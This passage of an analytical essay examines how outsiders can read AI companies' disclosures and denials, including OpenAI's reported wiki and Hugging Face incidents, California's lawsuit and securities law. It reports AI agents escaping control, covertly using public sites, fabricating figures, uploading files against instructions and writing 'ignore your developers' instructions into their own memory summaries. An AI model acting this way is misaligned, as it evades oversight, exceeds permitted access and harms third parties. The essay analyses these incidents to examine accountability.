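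The dates are relevant to what OpenAI knew. SiliconANGLE dates the first successful post to 24 May and the first visits from addresses on OpenAI's network in San Francisco to 21 June. The visitor browsed as a person would, and the agents stopped editing the next day.

OpenAI then had at least two occasions to mention the wiki, both listed in the timeline in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026). On 26 August the company published its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in without mentioning the wiki. On 31 August it answered a letter that 29 members of Congress had sent three weeks earlier.

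One question in that letter (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) was how often in the past year a model had acted outside its authorised boundary in training, tests or internal use. An accurate count should have included the wiki incident. Another question was about incidents affecting other companies "in similar ways, such as breaching internal systems". OpenAI might truthfully have answered no, since the wiki was a public site and the agents had mostly posted messages on it.

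OpenAI answered neither. In a follow-up letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) listed nine matters the company had left open, including the count. He also noted that a footnote in its reply mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" without describing them. Readers of the footnote therefore knew that OpenAI had something it wasn't describing. This removes the doubt in Dye's model about whether a silent company has any news. But the footnote might have referred to events already in the published reports, and OpenAI had skipped so many questions that its silence on any one was only moderately suspicious.

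Two days later Reuters published its story. An OpenAI spokesperson told the agency that the company could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not been able to review, and Reuters and the researchers had declined to share it. But the spokesperson also said that the German activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident, which suggests that the company had already heard of the activity. OpenAI denied one allegation outright but did not deny that the agents were its own.

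Reuters published *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) the following day. OpenAI explained that it had historically treated misalignment as a research question to cover in publications, whereas it had handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident and disclosed it quickly. This is plausible, because OpenAI had published research on similar misbehaviour by its agents. It explains why OpenAI issued no press release in June, but not why it left the incident out of its answer to a direct question from Congress.

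Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that some investigators wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of activity, and that others at OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted. OpenAI's spokesperson replied, "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false." This denial covers the legal team and the investigation of one incident, but not executives, a wider investigation, or advice to keep quiet. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, summarised the exchange differently, writing that employees had described pressure from executives to keep quiet and that OpenAI had denied pressure from lawyers. Anyone relying on her summary would think the denial covered more than it does. The denial may be narrow simply because it answers the question Reuters asked, so its narrowness isn't good evidence of guilt.

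| Claim | How well the public evidence supports it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents used the wiki as a message board | Established, since OpenAI confirmed it |
| People on OpenAI's network visited the wiki just before the agents stopped | Strong, from records that the researchers analysed |
| Those people understood what they saw and stopped the agents | Inferred from the timing |
| OpenAI officials knew weeks before the story | Two unnamed people told Reuters so, and OpenAI has not said when it learned |
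| Lawyers resisted a wider investigation | Disputed, with four unnamed people against a narrow denial |
| OpenAI told the European Commission before Reuters published | Unknown |

The third and fourth claims can both be true, even though the visits were in June and "weeks" before September suggests July or August. The staff who saw the wiki may not have passed the news up, or nobody above them may have seen its importance. OpenAI's leaders could then not have understood what had happened in June, but have known by August and chosen to say nothing.

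The last row concerns a duty to report serious incidents under the EU's AI Act. On 7 September Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, told reporters, "We have indeed received an incident report," according to AFP's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026). He would not say when it had arrived. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* noted that nobody had explained which legal obligation the report was meant to satisfy. On 18 September Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) stated that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. The company may have sent something less than a formal report, but the Commission has published nothing that would settle the conflict between the two accounts. An outsider therefore can't treat the reported filing as a sign that OpenAI was open with regulators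 while silent in public.

Within hours of the report, volunteers were finding more sites that agents had used, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Independent researchers also reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online library of software, in May. According to Euractiv, OpenAI said that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. Saying that it could not confirm the claim is not a denial, and should hardly change an outsider's view of whether the claim is true.

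These discoveries suggest that OpenAI had disclosed only some of what it knew, but they can't show how much. In principle, researchers could estimate a company's disclosure rate by searching for incidents independently and checking what share the company had already made public. News coverage can't supply that figure, because finding an incident that the company has already disclosed isn't news.

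### OpenAI's disclosure deadlines

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). One model searched public code for exposed passwords to online services, and made up earnings figures when it couldn't get the real ones. Another added instructions to ignore its developers to summaries it wrote for its own later use, and OpenAI found 27 such summaries. OpenAI had told some agents to use only local files, but they uploaded a workbook to public sites so that others could fetch it.

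OpenAI also announced a procedure for future cases. Any employee can flag a case, and safety staff then assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI will publish within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation take longer. Employees can appeal to senior leadership if their managers overrule them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had found no information in November 2025 on any OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents, so until September outsiders could not tell when silence meant that OpenAI was late.

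The absence of an incident report should reassure outsiders to the extent that the company would have published one after an incident. This differs from the unravelling example, where the missing statement would have been good news, so its absence is a bad sign. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of an incident in a given quarter and notices 70% of incidents. If it publishes 10% of those it notices, a quarter without a report lowers the probability of an incident only from 50% to 48%. If it publishes 90%, the probability falls to 27%.

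OpenAI's deadlines move it towards the second case, but it is uncertain how far. The wiki incident would probably have missed both deadlines, because the slower track generally applies to complex cases that involve third parties. Security and legal obligations can also delay publication. Outsiders can't see when an employee flagged a case, so they can't check whether OpenAI met a deadline. The framework is also voluntary, which OpenAI attributes to the lack of a shared industry standard.

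The appeal procedure may do more good than the deadlines. A manager takes a bigger risk by suppressing a case if several employees know that it is waiting and that the company has promised in writing to publish it.

### Why an advanced laboratory might not warn

Companies can also stay silent about their models' abilities. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models a laboratory that has found solid evidence that its AI has a dangerous ability. A public warning would help others prepare, for instance by fixing vulnerable software. But because dangerous abilities are more common in advanced projects, the warning would also suggest to a rival that the laboratory has made progress, and the rival might speed up its own research.

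The laboratory in the model warns if:

cost of reporting < benefit of reporting − (loss if the rival speeds up × chance that it does)

The cost of disclosure includes outside validation and removing sensitive details, and it varies from case to case. An advanced laboratory loses more by disclosing because it has a bigger lead to lose.

In Ding's worked example, the benefit is 4 and the cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. The loss is 3 for an advanced laboratory and 1 for a less advanced one, and 70% of laboratories with evidence of danger are advanced. The rival gains by speeding up only if there is at least a 60% chance that the laboratory that issued the warning is advanced.

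If the rival always sped up after a warning, advanced laboratories would warn only 8% of the time and less advanced ones 25%. Fewer than half of all warnings would come from advanced laboratories, so speeding up would not be worthwhile. If the rival never sped up, both kinds would warn equally often, 70% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and speeding up would be worthwhile. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after about 61% of warnings, and advanced laboratories publish their evidence 18% of the time and less advanced ones 28%.

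An outsider can use the same numbers to interpret the absence of a warning. Ding assumes that 20% of all laboratories have such evidence.

| Type of laboratory | Chance it has evidence of danger | Chance after no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 20% | 16% |
| Advanced | 64% | 59% |
| Less advanced | 8% | 6% |

The lack of a warning lowers the concern in every row, but it is weaker evidence for an advanced laboratory, where the odds fall by 18%, than for a less advanced one, where they fall by 28%. If the model holds, outsiders should be least reassured by silence from the companies where dangerous abilities are most likely.

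Ding chose the inputs for illustration, so only the direction of the gap applies to real companies, and even that depends on assumptions. The model leaves out customers and investors, who may reward a company for looking advanced. If that reward is large enough, advanced laboratories would warn more readily, as critics of Anthropic's Mythos announcement suspected. Ding cites research on earnings forecasts in which firms with better prospects have more reason to speak, even though competitors respond. The direction also reverses if a laboratory's lead is so large that its rival gives up.

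There is some evidence that rivals react to news of progress. Ding notes that OpenAI reported starting a project on a famous mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But he says public records can't show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release plans, and the mathematics episode did not involve a safety warning.

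The model also predicts more warnings if laboratories can report confidentially to the people who would fix the problem. The share of public warnings that lead the rival to speed up falls from 61% to 8%, and advanced laboratories report 31% of the time instead of 18%. About a third of those reports would be confidential, so people outside the channel would still see silence in those cases.

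## Legal penalties for false statements

Laws against false statements add to *L*, the extra loss a company suffers when somebody shows that its denial was false. These laws cover only some statements, and few of them punish a company for saying nothing.

In the earlier example of organisations about to sell shares, half of those that knew of a problem denied it, and a denial lowered the concern only from 20% to 14%. Suppose a new penalty cuts that proportion to 5%, but also makes lawyers nervous, so that only 60% of the other organisations issue denials, down from 80%. Denials become rarer, but each one lowers the concern from 20% to 4%.

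Penalties do much less about ignorance, because most of them spare people who sincerely believed what they said.

### US securities law

Rule 10b-5, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 1942, is the main American ban on misleading investors. It forbids untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities, including shares in private companies. It also forbids leaving out a material fact if the omission makes the rest of the statement misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

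Investors who sue must show that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was. Since 1995 they have had to present facts that strongly suggest this before they can demand the company's internal documents, so they start with the same lack of access as other outsiders.

In 1977 and 1978, Basic Inc. publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, though it had been discussing a merger with Combustion Engineering since 1976. It then agreed to a merger at $46 a share, and shareholders who had sold for less sued. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the company argued that talks were immaterial until the two sides agreed on price and structure. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its size. By that test, an AI safety problem that has only a small chance of ruining a company may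 still be material.

In a footnote, the court treated "no comment" as generally equivalent to silence, which is not misleading unless the company has a duty to speak. It accepted that investors might read "no comment" as an admission if a company truthfully denied false rumours and declined to comment on true ones. So a refusal to comment can give outsiders strong evidence without exposing the company to legal risk.

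*Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) concerned a company that owned terminals storing heavy fuel oil and did not discuss with investors a coming international limit on sulphur in ships' fuel. Its shares fell by about 41% in 2018 after it announced that customers were storing less of the oil. The Supreme Court unanimously held that private investors cannot sue over a pure omission under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, even if another rule required the company to disclose the fact. They can still sue over half-truths. Justice Sotomayor illustrated the difference with a child who eats a whole cake. Not telling his parents is a pure omission, while telling them he had dessert is a half-truth.

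The Supreme Court set out a separate test for opinions in *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company, wrote in the documents for a share sale that it believed its contracts were lawful. The government later sued it over alleged kickbacks, and investors argued that the statement had been false. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But it can mislead if the company omits facts about how it formed the opinion that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. A company that says "we believe our conduct is lawful" may therefore be liable if it never consulted a lawyer or ignored its lawyers' advice. An AI company's "low" risk rating is also an opinion, and by the same reasoning it implies that somebody made a serious assessment.

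Courts also dismiss claims over puffery, meaning praise or reassurance too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. The health insurer Cigna told investors that it had policies and procedures for complying with Medicare rules, but regulators later found serious failures. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court dismissed the investors' suit because the assurances were too generic.

The 1995 law gives forecasts a safe harbour. A company that labels a statement as forward-looking and adds specific warnings about what could go wrong is protected from private suits over it, even if the forecast fails. The protection does not cover statements in an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public.

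A negative disclosure can be as legally risky as a positive claim. In 2018 Google found that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that there had been no material changes to the risks it had already listed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that investors could sue over those reports, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

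The table applies these rules to sentences an AI company might address to investors, assuming that the subject is material.

| Sentence | Probable treatment in a Rule 10b-5 suit |
|---|---|
| "No comment" | Silence, so no liability without a duty to speak |
| "Safety guides everything we do" | Puffery |
| "We expect our next model to stay below the threshold" | A forecast, protected if the company adds specific warnings |
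| "We believe the risk from our models is low" | An opinion, misleading if the company hides that it barely looked |
| "We have published three incidents", from a company that knows of a fourth | Possibly a half-truth, depending on the context |
| "None of our models has ever entered another company's systems" | A statement of fact, with liability if the company knew better |

The sentences near the bottom are riskier to say if false, so they should reassure an outsider more. A company that switches from the last sentence to the second may only be following legal advice, but the second gives an outsider almost no information.

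### A denial that binds the speaker

Under the UK's Takeover Code, a company that says it does not intend to bid for another company generally cannot bid for it for six months. There are narrow exceptions, such as when the target's board agrees or a rival bidder appears. The Code also requires the statement to be as clear as possible, which limits evasive wording.

In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Shell was in early talks to buy BP. A Shell spokesperson denied it. The next day Shell issued a formal statement that it had no intention of making an offer, and confirmed that the six-month rule applied. The second statement was much better evidence than the first, because a company planning a bid could not have issued it without abandoning or delaying the bid.

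Suppose 30% of rumoured bidders plan to bid within six months. If 60% of those planning to bid and 90% of the others would issue an ordinary denial, a denial lowers the probability of a planned bid to 22%. If only 5% of those planning to bid and 50% of the others would make the binding statement, that statement lowers the probability to 4%. The rule can be enforced without proof that the speaker lied, because it restricts the speaker's conduct regardless of what the speaker believed.

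A takeover panel can hold a company to a statement that it won't bid because the statement is about the company's own future choices. A denial of a past incident can't bind a company in this way. AI companies' pledges to pause development are closer to a takeover statement, but no panel enforced them, and several companies rewrote them.

### Laws aimed at AI companies

Securities law protects people who trade shares, so a false statement about a danger to the public violates it only if the statement would also matter to investors. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, directly covers statements about AI risk.

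*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws, prohibits a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, or about how it manages that risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and not mislead anyone about whether they do.

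The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without real human oversight, or escaping control. The ban would not have covered Musk's statement about Grok's images or Meta's denial about its test sets.

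The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that sincerely believes a false statement can therefore still be liable if it had no reasonable basis for it. Anthropic's "very low" rating of February 2026 left out the platforms where its biological-weapons filters were off. The rating was probably sincere, so its exemption would depend on whether overlooking those platforms was reasonable.

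An analysis for the California Assembly shows that legislators added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation before passing the bill. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and only large developers can incur it, although the ban also covers smaller ones. A $1 million fine would not deter a company that expected to gain $50 million from a false reassurance, even if it were certain to be caught. Any deterrent would have to come from fines for repeated violations, the investigation or the publicity.

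SB 53 also limits how much companies can keep quiet about. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must also give the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most categories of incident require actual harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. The reports are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders will see only an anonymised annual summary, which the state must produce from January 2027.

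The law also makes false statements more likely to be exposed, because developers may not prevent staff who work on serious safety risks from taking certain concerns to the Attorney General or federal authorities, or punish them for doing so. If such an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A false denial about why a company fired a safety researcher is therefore riskier in California than it used to be. The law does not protect disclosures to journalists.

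New York's RAISE Act has its own ban on false or misleading statements. Governor Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that bring it closer to California's law. It will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments capped penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, which may add to the duties.

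The EU's AI Act has no general ban on false public statements about AI risk. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under a voluntary code that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A model posting thousands of messages on a little-used wiki may not meet the Act's definition, which could explain why accounts differ on whether OpenAI had to report that case.

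Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. The July 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), but the duties for general-purpose models already apply. The risk of a fine may make a company's answer to the Commission more reliable than its press release on the same subject, though outsiders rarely see the answer.

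### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came within weeks, over OpenAI's February 2026 release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to Fortune (2026), Altman called it the first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's system for rating dangerous abilities. OpenAI had committed not to release a high-risk model before putting safeguards in place.

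The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misalignment that the framework requires. If so, OpenAI broke its own framework, which the new law forbids. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". In a safety report published alongside the model, OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model had high cybersecurity ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked that autonomy.

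The allegation contains three separate claims, and the reply bears on each differently.

| Claim | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|
| The specific safeguards were missing | Argued that they were not required |
| The framework required them | Disputed, on the ground that the wording was ambiguous |
| The model had long-range autonomy | Denied, from indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts |

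An outsider should barely lower the probability of the first claim, because a company that had installed the safeguards would have had strong reason to say so. On the third claim, OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The denial is therefore weak evidence, because the indirect tests could have missed that ability.

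Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find the framework ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the wording before the release. Courts usually interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but nobody knows whether they would treat a safety framework the same way.

The good-faith exemption favours vague frameworks, because a company that writes a loose rule has more room to be reasonably mistaken about whether it complied. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which gives the Midas Project's side, objects that companies are writing the standards by which they are judged. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, thinks the law requires very little, since a company can choose and change its own plan as long as it is honest about it.

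The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no enforcement action over the release has become public since. The lack of one is weak evidence for OpenAI's reading, because the office may have doubted that it could win or decided that other cases mattered more. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards, this time for models it used internally on a large scale.

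### California's suit and the FTC's inquiries

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and the case is pending. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

The state alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public by assuring them that it used appropriate safeguards throughout development, monitored its models robustly, tested them in environments strong enough to contain them, and ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards during experiments, and in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

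If OpenAI missed the signs rather than ignoring them, its assurances may have been sincere. The state does not necessarily have to prove which it did, because under the Unfair Competition Law a statement can be unlawful if it is likely to deceive the public, whatever the speaker intended. The complaint cites OpenAI's own account that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face as evidence that its monitoring was poor.

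Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand it since the incident. He did not say that the earlier assurances were true. Companies often leave details out of their first response to a lawsuit on legal advice, so this omission means little for now. The formal answer to the complaint should be more informative.

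The suit has already made public one new figure, which is that OpenAI, according to the complaint, told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had not answered members of Congress who asked how often its models had acted outside their authorised limits. The two questions may use different definitions, and the count comes from OpenAI's opponent in court, but the company still gave a state investigator a figure that it had not given legislators. The office had served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state complains that OpenAI otherwise supplied mostly public material and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

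Smalley (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state wants a court order against the practices, repayment of money that people lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of some 240,000 communications. If a court counted 100,000 violations by OpenAI, the maximum would be $250 million for each defendant. The older consumer law could therefore cost a company far more than SB 53, and it has no exemption for good faith.

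The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is at an earlier stage. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had subpoenaed both companies and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and approached people at other AI companies. The FTC has not publicly identified any statement it considers false, so the inquiries are weak evidence about whether the companies told the truth.

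US law forbids deceptive business practices, and the FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can obtain an order and impose penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 privacy order. A safety assurance from a company already under such an order would deserve more weight than the same assurance from a company that isn't.

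### Safety claims in Anthropic's share sale

Before selling shares to the public, a company files a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors who buy the shares can sue over a false statement of material fact in it without proving that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. Unlike Rule 10b-5 as the court read it in *Macquarie*, Section 11 also applies when a company leaves out a fact the rules required it to include. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are liable too, unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. Their liability gives people outside the safety team a financial reason to check what the company says, which may make the company more likely to know about a risk and less likely to falsely deny it.

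The sums are also much larger than under the AI laws. If the shares that Anthropic sold in November fell 10% below the offering price because a false statement came to light, the buyers would lose about $8 billion, thousands of times SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation.

Anthropic changed its position on AI-accelerated research while it was preparing the sale. Its August risk report had put its models below the threshold for extra safeguards, which is a doubling of the pace of progress through automation. On 10 November, it stated in its amended S-1 that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models. Under its policy, the threshold is met if the doubling is either observed or expected.

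The sentence explains the basis for Anthropic's decision. A quick reader might take it to mean that the current models had not doubled the pace, but it does not rule out that they had. Five days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. If Anthropic's own measurements pointed to the same conclusion, the sentence would still be literally true. *Omnicare* is relevant to whether it would also be misleading. The safe harbour for forecasts excludes initial public offerings, so it would not help Anthropic, but judges give some protection to forecasts with specific warnings.

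An outsider can't tell how much the filing caused the change. Anthropic may have changed its view because of new evidence or METR's estimate, or because lawyers did not want to defend the August position in court.

Companies are rarely sued for warning investors too much, so lawyers add every risk they can think of to such a filing, and many of the warnings are close to routine. An admission of risk in an S-1 is therefore weaker evidence than the same admission made voluntarily elsewhere. This admission may also have appealed to investors, who could take faster research as a sign that the company was ahead of its rivals. But if Anthropic had written in its S-1 that AI had not doubled the pace of its research, it would have exposed itself to claims from everyone who bought the shares, and outsiders could have given that denial far more weight than the one in the August report.

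## How company denials have held up outside AI

Penalties give companies a reason not to lie, but outsiders can't infer from them how often companies' denials prove false. The AI industry is too young for anyone to measure that rate. Listed companies provide better evidence, because accusations against them are public and dated, and within a few years many of those accused have faced a regulator, corrected their accounts or collapsed.

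### Denials of short sellers' reports

An activist short seller bets that a company's share price will fall and then publishes a report explaining why it should. *Responding to Activist Short Sellers* (Brendel and Ryans, 2021) covers 351 such reports on US-listed companies, published by 25 short sellers between 1996 and 2018. More than half alleged fraud. The paper records how each company responded within two weeks and what happened to it later.

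Companies denied the claims in 28% of the short sellers' reports and did not respond to 69%. Some responded in more than one way. No company in the sample simply admitted that the short seller was right. The only such admission the researchers knew of outside the sample was by the head of the Spanish Wi-Fi company Let's Gowex in 2014.

| Company's response | Share of reports | SEC accounting enforcement | Delisting | Acquisition | None of these |
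|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 28% | 3% | 26% | 22% | 49% |
| Additional information | 12% | 2% | 30% | 23% | 44% |
| Lawsuit, or threat of one | 6% | 0% | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Internal investigation | 4% | 29% | 50% | 7% | 14% |
| No response | 69% | 7% | 24% | 15% | 55% |
| All reports | 100% | 6% | 25% | 18% | 51% |

SEC accounting enforcement means a public action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) over a company's accounts. The four outcomes in each row add up to 100%, give or take rounding, so a row gives the fate of the companies that responded in that way. Dividing the odds of an outcome after a denial by its odds across all reports gives the denial's likelihood ratio:

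enforcement: (0.03/0.97) ÷ (0.06/0.94) ≈ 0.48

delisting: (0.26/0.74) ÷ (0.25/0.75) ≈ 1.05

After a denial, an outsider should have lowered their estimated probability of enforcement from 6% to 3% and barely changed their estimate for delisting.

Brendel and Ryans misread these figures in two places. They write that companies that later faced enforcement had denied only 3% of the reports, but 3% is the share of denying companies that later faced enforcement. If they were right, the likelihood ratio would be about 0.1 and a denial would be strong evidence of innocence. The percentages imply that roughly 22 companies faced enforcement and that three of them (14%) had issued denials, compared with 29% of the other companies.

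Three cases are too few for a precise estimate. One more would have raised the ratio to about 0.6, and one fewer would have cut it to about 0.3. When the researchers adjusted for company characteristics such as size and profitability, they found no statistically significant link between denials and any of the outcomes. Later corrections to the accounts are a slightly better test because there were more of them. About 10% of the companies that issued denials restated their accounts, against 15% of all targets, a ratio of about 0.63.

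Shares in companies that denied the report also lost about as much over the following year as shares in companies that said nothing. In the three days around the report, shares in companies that issued denials fell by an average of 14% relative to the market, while shares in silent companies did not move. Over the following year, the first group lost a further 30% and the second lost 31%.

### Why enforcement is an imperfect test

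SEC enforcement doesn't reliably show whether a short seller's allegation was true. The SEC weighs the likely penalty against the cost of an investigation, so it leaves some true allegations alone. In many of the reports, the short seller also argued only that a business was bad, which isn't an offence. Brendel and Ryans found that 64% of the enforcement actions that followed the reports addressed issues the short seller had raised, so about a third did not confirm the allegation.

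A denial may also discourage the SEC from investigating, because it signals that the company will fight. Suppose half of all allegations are true, whether or not the company denies them, and the SEC acts only on true ones. If it acts on 14% of those when the company is silent but only 6% when the company denies them, enforcement will follow 7% of silences and 3% of denials. These match the figures in the table, even though a denial in this example is no evidence of whether the allegation is true.

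Another bias works in the opposite direction, making denials look worse. Companies responded to 52% of the quarter of reports that caused the largest share price falls, and to 24% of the rest. Denials therefore came disproportionately from companies that faced more credible accusations.

The study's definition of a denial also covers any hostile response, including insults aimed at the short seller, so the 0.48 is an average across abuse and point-by-point rebuttals. A detailed rebuttal may be better evidence than that average suggests, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

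A denial can win over investors and still leave something out. In August 2019 the analyst Harry Markopolos accused General Electric of accounting fraud, and its shares fell 11% in a day. The company rebutted the claims and the price recovered. The SEC investigated and found violations related to issues Markopolos had raised, and General Electric agreed to pay $200 million in December 2020.

Ahn, Bushman and Patatoukas, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Looking Under the Hood of Activist Fraud Campaigns*, found that in a third of the campaigns they studied, the accused company's share price fell and rebounded within five days. A year later, these companies had done no better than the rest. The accuser's own stake was more informative. Companies whose shares had been heavily shorted before the report did about 25 percentage points worse over the next year than those whose shares had been lightly shorted,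 and they were more likely to face lawsuits, restatements and delistings.

### Internal investigations and lawsuits

Announcing an internal investigation was the worst sign in Brendel and Ryans's data, although it can sound more reassuring to an outsider than a denial because the company seems to have nothing to fear. Only 14 companies in the sample announced one, usually by an outside law firm. Four of them later faced SEC enforcement (a likelihood ratio of about 6), and seven lost their stock exchange listing (a ratio of 3).

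The investigations probably didn't cause these outcomes. Most listed US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must investigate when they see clear warning signs of fraud, and an investigation is too expensive to start over a frivolous claim. The announcement therefore showed that the board, which had access to internal evidence, took the allegation seriously.

Announcing an investigation did not commit a company to publishing the findings. Lawyers run these investigations partly so that legal privilege will keep the findings confidential unless the company chooses to release them. Three of the 14 companies announced that the investigation had cleared them, and six disclosed wrongdoing. The other five released nothing, and all were delisted. An outsider should therefore treat "we are investigating" as mildly bad news at first, and as worse news if months pass without a result.

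The researchers expected a lawsuit against the short seller to be a credible signal, because it costs money and lets the accuser demand internal documents. But of the 20 or so companies that sued or threatened to, half were later delisted. The investment site Hedge Fund Alpha published a newer count of 906 companies that short sellers had targeted. Twenty-four sued, and none of their share prices had caught up with the S&P 500 by August 2025. Short sellers' targets usually do badly whether they sue or not, so this is weak evidence that suing is a bad sign, but better evidence that it isn't a good one.

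### "No material weakness"

Companies can choose whether to deny a short seller's report, but US law requires listed companies to report every year on their internal controls, the procedures that keep their accounts accurate. Outsiders therefore learn nothing from the fact that a company has reported. The requirement comes from Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Managers must say whether the controls work, and at larger companies the auditor must give an opinion too. Managers can't call the controls effective if they know of a material weakness, the most serious category of flaw, so calling them effective is a negative disclosure.

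Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that later corrected accounting errors traceable to weak controls. Only 32.4% of those companies had reported a weakness while their accounts were wrong. The others had told investors that their controls were effective, and their auditors had agreed. The share that reported a weakness fell over time.

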